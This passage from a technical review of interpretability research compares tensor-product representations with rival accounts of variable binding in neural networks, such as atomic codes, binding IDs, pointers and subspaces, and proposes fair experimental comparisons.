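The two algorithms predict different patterns of confidence. The Clock gives an equally strong signal for all pairs of numbers, while the Pizza's signal weakens as the numbers get further apart and vanishes for opposite numbers such as 0 and 6. A network can make up for this by using several circles, with the numbers spaced differently on each.

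The difference between the algorithms is close to the difference between binding and bundling. If the points are treated as complex numbers, adding their angles means multiplying them, which is how the complex-number version of Plate's scheme binds two vectors. Averaging the points is a form of bundling. An analyst who found that a network places numbers on circles would still not know whether it binds or bundles them.

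Zhong and colleagues argued that the algorithm a network learns depends on its architecture, in particular on whether its attention weights are learned or always equal. Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025) dispute this in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, concluding that both architectures use the same algorithm. They group all the neurons that belong to one learned representation and study the shape their activations form together, rather than interpreting neurons one by one. They compared these shapes across hundreds of circuits and found them equivalent in the two architectures.

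*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion in a different way. It argues that both kinds of network use an approximate version of the Chinese remainder theorem. Under that theorem, for example, you can identify any number below 15 from its remainders after division by 3 and by 5. In a Pizza network that adds modulo 59, one group of neurons favours answers spaced about 59/15 = 3.93 apart, so a neuron that is strongly active for one number is also strongly active for those four above and four below it. Groups with other spacings narrow down the answer.

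The paper accepts that Clock and Pizza networks differ at a low level, so whether they use one algorithm or two depends partly on how much detail the description includes. But both sides of the dispute had to look beyond the circles to how later neurons use them. Researchers who have fitted a TPR to a list-reversing network face a similar problem, because the TPR fits equally well whether the decoder recovers each letter by unbinding or has neurons that each recognise a particular combination of letters.

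### When the differences matter

One response is that explanations don't need to be unique. Méloux and colleagues discuss the pragmatic view that an explanation is good enough if it lets people predict and control what the network does. They note that defenders of distributed alignment search relied partly on this view when they replied to the criticism of subspace patching. They also mention Lagrangian and Hamiltonian mechanics, which describe the world in different terms but make identical predictions.

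This response is convincing when the explanations agree on every prediction of interest. For example, doubling DISCOVER's filler vectors and halving *W* changes none of the encodings, so there is no reason to prefer either set of numbers. But the difference between atomic and systematic codes matters to someone who wants to predict the vector for a new combination, even if someone who only wants to swap familiar nouns in a sentence can ignore it.

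Two explanations may also agree on all the usual test data but disagree about a rare input that somebody cares about, which is easy to miss. In *When Are Two Networks the Same?*, Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues (2026) trained an image classifier to label any picture with a small black diamond in the corner as a 9. Comparing its outputs on ordinary pictures before and after this training missed the change. Comparing the weights detected it, because their method covers all possible inputs.

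The method works only for networks built from additions and multiplications, without the usual nonlinear functions. It also counts two networks as the same whenever their outputs are always proportional, even if they compute those outputs differently. It could therefore confirm that two explanations agree on every input, but it couldn't show which one describes the steps the network takes.

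## Comparing with rival accounts on equal terms

A good score for a TPR is weak evidence for it if a rival account predicts the same score. In one rival account, the network has a separate direction for every filler in every role. In others, it tags the words that belong together, follows pointers to them, or keeps each variable in its own subspace. Many results fit several of these accounts, so the useful experiments are those where the accounts predict different results.

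### A direction for every pair

The plainest form of the linear representation hypothesis is not a serious rival, because a sum of word directions loses word order. But defenders of the hypothesis can treat cats-as-subject and cats-as-object as separate concepts. A sentence's vector is then a sum of unrelated vectors, one for each pair of word and role, which is the atomic code again. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a natural tool for finding such a code, because it learns directions without any built-in relation between them.

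Every tensor-product representation (TPR) is a sum of vectors, one for each filler-role pair. A model that fits a separate, unconstrained vector to each pair can therefore always match the pairs used in the fit at least as well as a TPR. A TPR can outperform this model only by using fewer parameters or by predicting pairs left out of the fit.

### Echoes in a sparse autoencoder

If networks bind fillers to roles, SAEs should report multiple features for the same concept. *Relational Composition in Neural Networks* (Wattenberg and Viégas, 2024) considers a network that has *m* concepts, each with its own direction, and stores an ordered pair of items as *x* + *Ay*, where *A* is a fixed matrix. This is a form of matrix binding. If *A* is random, it turns each concept's direction *v* into a new direction *Av* that is nearly perpendicular to all the old ones. The stored vectors are then sparse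 sums of 2*m* directions, so an SAE would report 2*m* features. Its output would not show that *v* and *Av* stand for the same concept in different positions.

They call the duplicates echo features. A list of three items would produce three copies of each concept. In McCoy and colleagues' letter networks, 26 letters and 21 bidirectional roles could produce 546 features.

Echoes could also mislead attempts to steer a model. Suppose one layer adds *A* times the previous token's vector to the current token's vector, and *v* is the direction for toxic content. Then *v* means that the current word is toxic, and *Av* means that the previous one was. A probe trained only on text ending in harmless words would learn *Av*, and it might predict toxic output well. But subtracting *Av* would erase only the record of the previous word's toxicity. If the next word depends more on the current one, the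 edit would do little. Wattenberg and Viégas suggest this may be why several researchers have found that the best vector for predicting a behaviour is not the best for controlling it. They call the argument speculative and leave open whether real networks behave this way.

Binding and an atomic code both predict one feature for *doctor* as subject and another for *doctor* as object, so finding the two features would not distinguish between the accounts. Binding also predicts that a single matrix turns every noun's subject feature into its object feature. To test this with 77 nouns, a researcher could reduce the features to about 20 dimensions, fit the matrix on 60 nouns and predict the object features of the other 17. Repeating the test with the object features shuffled across nouns would provide a null baseline.

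None of the studies covered here runs that test. The closest is *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations*, in which Zhang Enyan and R. Thomas McCoy trained SAEs on sentence vectors and matched each feature to the concept it tracked best. Their list contained only role-specific concepts, such as *doctor* as subject. Their quality score is the probability that a feature is more active on a sentence with the concept than on one without it. A feature that responded equally to *doctor* in either role would still score over 99% for *doctor* as subject, because only about one in 77 of the other sentences has a doctor as object. High scores are therefore weak evidence that the features are specific to a role. Lee and colleagues ask whether some SAE features are products of simpler components, but they do not test this.

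### Four methods from one formula

Zhang and McCoy mainly aim to show that TPRs explain why four popular interpretability methods work. They fitted linearly transformed TPRs to recurrent networks that copy or reverse six numbers, and to six language and embedding models that read sentences of the form "the SUBJECT will VERB the OBJECT", made from 77 occupations and five verbs. They then used each fitted formula to build their own version of each method.

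**Additive analogies.** If two sentences differ only in that *lawyer* replaces *doctor* as the subject, the formula makes the difference between their vectors

*W*((*lawyer* − *doctor*) ⊗ *subject*)

The rest of the sentence cancels out, so the same difference should turn any sentence about a doctor into the matching sentence about a lawyer. Differences computed this way did at least as well on analogies as differences between the models' own vectors.

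**Linear probes.** Reading the subject takes three steps: approximately undoing *W*, unbinding the subject role, and taking the dot product of the result with every filler vector. Each step is linear, so the three combine into one matrix, which serves as a linear probe without being trained as one. On EmbeddingGemma, this constructed probe identified the subject in 100% of sentences and a trained probe in 99.8%. Elsewhere the constructed probe was less accurate than the trained one, with 89.6% against 99.3% for subjects in ModernBERT and 71.7% against 85.1% for the fifth number in an LSTM (a type of recurrent network) that copies its input.

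The same calculation for a single filler and role gives the weights of one feature in a sparse autoencoder (SAE). Repeating it for 77 subjects, 77 objects and five verbs gives an SAE with 159 features.

The activation patching test used prompts such as "the actor will see the student. the student will be seen by the", and a version with *linguist* in place of *actor*. An ordinary patch copies an activation from one run into the other. The constructed patch instead uses the fitted formula to compute the difference that the new subject makes, which saves a run of the model. The effects of the two kinds of patch correlated at 0.9998 or higher across layers and token positions in all three language models tested.

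None of these derivations requires a tensor product. Like the equations for letter lists, analogies and patches work just as well if each pair has its own arbitrary vector. A probe or an SAE can still pick out each pair if the pair vectors are distinct enough. The four results are evidence that pair vectors combine by addition, which both accounts assume.

The fitted formulas were also large enough to act as free lists. For the sentences, each filler vector had at least 128 numbers for a vocabulary of 82 words, and each role vector had four numbers for three roles. At those sizes, *W* can turn each pair's grid into any vector. The formulas for the number sequences were also more than large enough for this.

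In a GRU that reverses sequences, a trained linear probe found the first number in only 58.7% of cases, yet the GRU's decoder gave the right output for 99.96% of the vectors the TPR computed. A free list of pair vectors could have produced exactly the same fitted vectors, which weakens Zhang and McCoy's use of this result as evidence for TPRs over the linear representation hypothesis.

### An uneven match between sparse autoencoders

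The SAE experiment compares the two accounts directly. A supervised SAE represents the atomic account, and it learns from labels which of the 159 pairs each feature should stand for. In all six models, it explained more of the variance in the activations than the SAE built from the TPR, averaging 98% compared with 96%.

The comparison was unfair to both sides. The supervised SAE was trained to reconstruct activations, while the constructed SAE was not. But the TPR had more adjustable parameters. For each activation dimension, its *W* alone has at least 512, while the supervised SAE's two matrices together have 318.

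A high reconstruction score also doesn't establish that an account is right. In Qwen3-8B, the TPR predicted only 71% of the variance when it computed vectors from the words alone, while the SAE built from that same TPR reconstructed 99%. The SAE could do this because it starts from the real activation and rebuilds it out of 159 directions, so it retains much that the formula never predicted. The first 159 principal components, the directions along which the activations vary most, would be a useful baseline.

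Zhang and McCoy also ran an exploratory test on withheld pairs, where the accounts differ. For sequences with at least one withheld pair, the decoders gave the right output for 82% to 100% of the fitted vectors. For sentence embeddings, the variance explained fell only slightly, from 97% to 95%. These results favour a systematic code over an atomic one, but they fitted no systematic rival, such as a formula that adds a filler vector to a role vector.

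### Tags for words that belong together

A transformer has another way to link words, because each word keeps its own vector. In *How do Language Models Bind Entities in Context?*, Feng and Steinhardt (2023) gave models short texts saying that Alice lives in the capital of France and Bob in the capital of Thailand, without naming either city, and then asked where one of them lives. They propose that the model adds a pair of matching tags, which they call binding IDs, to its activations at *Alice* and *France*, and a different pair at *Bob* and *Thailand*. In their account, the model answers a question about Bob by finding the country whose tag matches his.

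They tested this in LLaMA 30B, starting with two simple predictions. Replacing the activations at *France* with those for a country from another prompt should make the model place Alice in the new country, and it did. Changing the model's information about where the two names or countries appeared in the text should make little difference, because the tags are part of the activations. This prediction also held, except that the model generally preferred countries later in the text.

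Next they edited the tags themselves. They estimated the difference between the second country tag and the first by averaging over 500 samples, then added it at the first country and subtracted it at the second. They did the same for the people. The table shows how often the model still gave the original answer:

| Edit | Question about the first person | Question about the second person |
|---|---|---|
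| None | 0.99 | 1.00 |
| Swap the countries' tags | 0.00 | 0.03 |
| Swap the people's tags | 0.00 | 0.01 |
| Swap both | 0.97 | 0.99 |
| Random vectors of the same length | 0.97–0.98 | 1.00 |

The double swap is the most convincing row. Each edit alone reverses the answers, but making both edits restores the original answers, which is hard to explain as general damage.

The tags also transferred between tasks. With three people in the prompt, Feng and Steinhardt erased the tags and inserted ones estimated from other material. Accuracy was 0.88 with tags from the same task, 0.80 with tags from a task about fruit and 0.71 with tags from one about coloured shapes, compared with about 0.3 when they inserted random vectors or nothing. Accuracy was only 0.47 with tags from a task based on biographies, and one question-answering task involved a different mechanism.

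The tags seem to record order of mention. Dai, Heinzerling and Inui (2024), in *Representational Analysis of Binding in Language Models*, gave models lists of seven items and the boxes that hold them. One list starts with coffee in Box Z, a stone in Box M and a map in Box H. In the middle layers of Llama 2 7B, they found a direction along which the boxes line up in the order they appear. They then moved the vector for the first box along that direction in equal steps. In one example, one to six steps changed the model's answer for Box Z from *coffee* to *stone*, *map*, *map*, *string*, *watch* and *meat*. The answers follow the list except that *map* appears twice and the fourth item, *coat*, is missing. Dai and colleagues explain that each place in the order covers a range of values, so a step can fall short of the next range or jump over it.

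Tags arranged like this would make poor roles for a TPR. If they lay exactly on a line at equal distances, the third would equal twice the second minus the first. The role vectors would then be linearly dependent, and a TPR could not keep three pairs separate in one vector. A transformer can still use such tags because it spreads the pairs over different tokens.

*Cell-Based Representation of Relational Binding in Language Models* (2026) reports another subspace that carries information about which items belong together. Steering along it still changed the models' answers in the same way after the researchers altered the discourse.

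### Positions, names and pointers

Most early evidence for order-based tags came from short lists. *Mixing Mechanisms* (Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger, 2025) tested lists of up to 20 groups and compared three mechanisms a model could use to answer "What does Ann love?". The positional mechanism goes to the right position in the list, the lexical mechanism looks for the group that contains *Ann*, and the reflexive mechanism follows a pointer, set up earlier, to the answer word itself.

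Their experiment uses two prompts:

- Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie, and Tim loves tea. What does Tim love?
- Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam, and Tim loves tea. What does Ann love?

They copied the residual stream at the last token of the second prompt into the run on the first, at the layer just before the model retrieves the answer. Each mechanism predicts a different result:

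| What the copied vector carries | Answer to the first prompt |
|---|---|
| The second position | jam |
| The name *Ann* | ale |
| A pointer to *pie* | pie |
| Nothing that affects retrieval | tea |

In the third row, the patch might have copied the finished answer *pie* instead of a pointer. To test this, they replaced the answer in the second prompt with *cod*, which does not occur in the first. The patch no longer transferred the answer. Patching one layer later did produce *cod*, so the model can give a word that is missing from its prompt. The earlier vector must therefore have held a pointer whose target was missing from the first prompt.

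In Gemma 2 2B with 20 groups, position determined the answer at the start and end of the list but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle, where names and pointers mattered more. Many of the remaining answers came from groups near the right position, as if the model's record of position were blurred.

Gur-Arieh and colleagues then wrote a formula for the model's probabilities. It sums a bell curve centred on the position, a spike for the name and a spike for the pointer. On a scale where 1 is a perfect match, the formula scored 0.95 on average, compared with 0.44 for an account in which position alone determines the answer and 0.50 for equal probabilities on all groups.

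The gap between 0.95 and 0.44 exaggerates the case against position, because the full formula has 44 numbers fitted to data, while the position-only model has none and puts all its probability on a single group. A version of the formula that uses position alone, with the bell curve but no spikes, averages 0.76. The rise from 0.76 to 0.95 is the fair measure of what names and pointers add, and it is still large.

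These accounts mostly describe how a model finds an answer, whereas a TPR describes how one vector stores several items, so both could be true of the same model. Tags cannot replace binding in the full-stop vectors that McCoy and colleagues studied, because adding several words and their tags into one vector would not preserve which tag goes with which word. Tags and binding are rival explanations for vectors that hold one word and its place, which include many of the vectors in a transformer.

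### Separate subspaces and curved features

A network could also keep each variable in its own part of the activation space. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* looks for nearly independent subspaces of this kind. Lee and colleagues cite a similar 2026 finding by Shai and colleagues that transformers can learn factored representations of the hidden variables behind their data.

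If one subspace holds the subject and another the object, the sentence's vector is the sum of a subject part and an object part, just as in a TPR with a slot for each role. The TPR account is stronger because it also requires one linear map to turn every noun's subject part into its object part, whereas separate subspaces could use unrelated codes. The test is again to fit the map on some nouns and use it to predict the object parts of the others.

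The accounts differ more when two properties of the same object vary. With ten colours and ten shapes, separate subspaces need at most 20 dimensions, while the tensor product of colour and shape can take up 100. Counting the dimensions along which the object vectors vary could therefore distinguish the accounts, unless the colour and shape vectors are confined to a few dimensions.

Features can also have more than one dimension. Engels and colleagues found in 2024 that language models arrange days of the week in a circle. This counts against a strict view in which every concept has its own unrelated direction, but it isn't evidence for binding, because a TPR's filler vectors can have any arrangement. If a model uses a TPR, then in sentences with two days, such as one about a meeting that moves from Monday to Thursday, the old day and the new day should lie on two versions of the same circle.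 The second might be stretched or tilted, but the days stay in order around it as long as the linear map between the two doesn't collapse the circle. An atomic code could have a circle for one role and scattered points for the other.

### What to edit in a swap

Suppose an experimenter wants a model to answer as if Alice lived in Thailand and Bob in France. All the accounts allow an edit that does this, so a successful swap cannot favour any of them. They differ in what has to change, and in whether an edit estimated from other countries should work:

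| Account | Edit | Result of an edit estimated from other countries |
|---|---|---|
| Separate vector for every pair | Replace each country's pair vector with the one for the other place | No definite prediction |
| Strict TPR | Add each country's vector bound to the difference between the two roles | The other countries interfere with the answer |
| Tags | Swap the two tags, whatever the countries are | Alice lives in Thailand and Bob in France |
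| Pointer to a position | Change the vector at the end of each question so that it points to the other position | The same swap, because the edit does not involve countries |

The example vectors for *cats* (1, 0), *dogs* (0, 1), *subject* (1, 1) and *object* (1, −1) show why a TPR predicts interference. The edit that moves a noun from subject to object is the noun bound to *object* − *subject*, which is (0, −2). This edit has rows (0, −2) and (0, 0) for *cats*, and rows (0, 0) and (0, −2) for *dogs*.

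Applying the edit for *dogs* to *cats* ⊗ *subject*, which has rows (1, 1) and (0, 0), gives a matrix with rows (1, 1) and (0, −2). Unbinding the object role from this matrix gives (0, 1), which is *dogs*, so the edit has put the wrong noun in the object role. With tags, the *dogs* edit would turn *cats* into an object, because every noun's edit is the same vector.

Feng and Steinhardt reversed nearly all the answers in prompts with two people by using an edit averaged over many countries. This favours tags over a strict TPR, but not decisively. If the vectors for countries have a lot in common, the average edit would contain much of the edit that a TPR requires for any one country.

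A fitted TPR can also imitate tags exactly. If every filler and role vector has an extra entry of 1, the grid contains the filler and the role separately as well as their product, and *W* can keep the separate parts and discard the product. A good fit therefore cannot rule out tags. A better test is to compare an average edit with one computed for the particular country. The country-specific edit should work better if the network multiplies, but no better if it uses tags. Prompts with two people leave almost no room for improvement, so the test needs harder prompts, such as those with three people, where tags from the same task reached 0.88.

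### How to run a fair contest

A comparison needs at least three formulas for what a filler contributes in a given role: a freely fitted vector for each filler-role pair, the sum of a filler vector and a role vector, and a linear transformation of the product of those two vectors. The researcher should fix the roles before fitting all three formulas to the same activations, without using the network's outputs.

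Matching the accounts in size takes some care. For the letter networks of McCoy and colleagues, a free list has about a third more adjustable numbers than the TPR. Making all the list's vectors combinations of a few shared directions reduces that count. With 43 directions, the list has 26,294 numbers, slightly fewer than the TPR's 26,604. A comparison at one matched size is still not very informative, because most of the TPR's numbers are in *W*, so it is better to compare the two at several sizes. If filler and role vectors have ten numbers each instead of 20, the TPR has 6,934 numbers, and a free list of about that size has only 11 directions. If the network uses the same code for a letter in every position, the TPR should lose accuracy more slowly as both shrink.

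A parameter count leaves out some of an account's freedom to fit a network. Description length captures more of it by measuring how many bits it takes to state a formula and then correct its errors. Choosing one of five role schemes adds only about 2.3 bits. The 47 rules that Soulos and colleagues wrote for SCAN would add far more, so they would shorten the total description only if they saved even more bits on correcting errors.

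The three formulas should then be tested on the same withheld pairs. A free list cannot predict these pairs, so addition is the main rival to multiplication. In the earlier example with single numbers, multiplication predicts 20 for *dogs* as object. Addition predicts 16, because the object number for *cats* is 6 more than its subject number. Like tags, addition is a strong rival only for vectors that hold a single word.

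Finally, researchers should use every formula to make the same edits, at a strength chosen on separate examples. As in *Mixing Mechanisms*, they should use prompts for which each account predicts a different word. They could also include borrowed edits, for which tags and products predict different answers.

### Comparisons made so far

The existing comparisons each meet some of these conditions:

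| Comparison | Equal size | Withheld pairs | Edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| TPR probe and linear probes on Othello, by Lee and colleagues | Partly, with compressed linear probes | No | Both nearly perfect |
| Tools built from TPRs and ordinary tools, by Zhang and McCoy | No | Only for the TPR | Patches with nearly identical effects |
| Average tag edits and random vectors, by Feng and Steinhardt | Yes, in length | No | Only the tag edits changed the answers |
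| Position alone and three mechanisms, by Gur-Arieh and colleagues | No | Not applicable | Different answers predicted for each mechanism |

In their experiment on hand-built networks, McCoy and colleagues checked their method against known answers. The experiment did not compare two fitted formulas on a trained network.

None of the studies covered here fits a TPR and binding IDs to the same activations, or compares a TPR with a free list of equal size on edits involving withheld pairs. The prompts about people and countries would suit both experiments. With three people, a researcher could withhold some countries from each place in the list, fit the three formulas to the activations at the country names, and use each formula to move a withheld country to a new place. The free list could not compute the edit. Binding IDs are added, so they would give the same edit for every country, while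 the TPR would compute a different one for each. If the TPR's edits worked no better than the shared edit, the results at these tokens would not favor the TPR over binding IDs.
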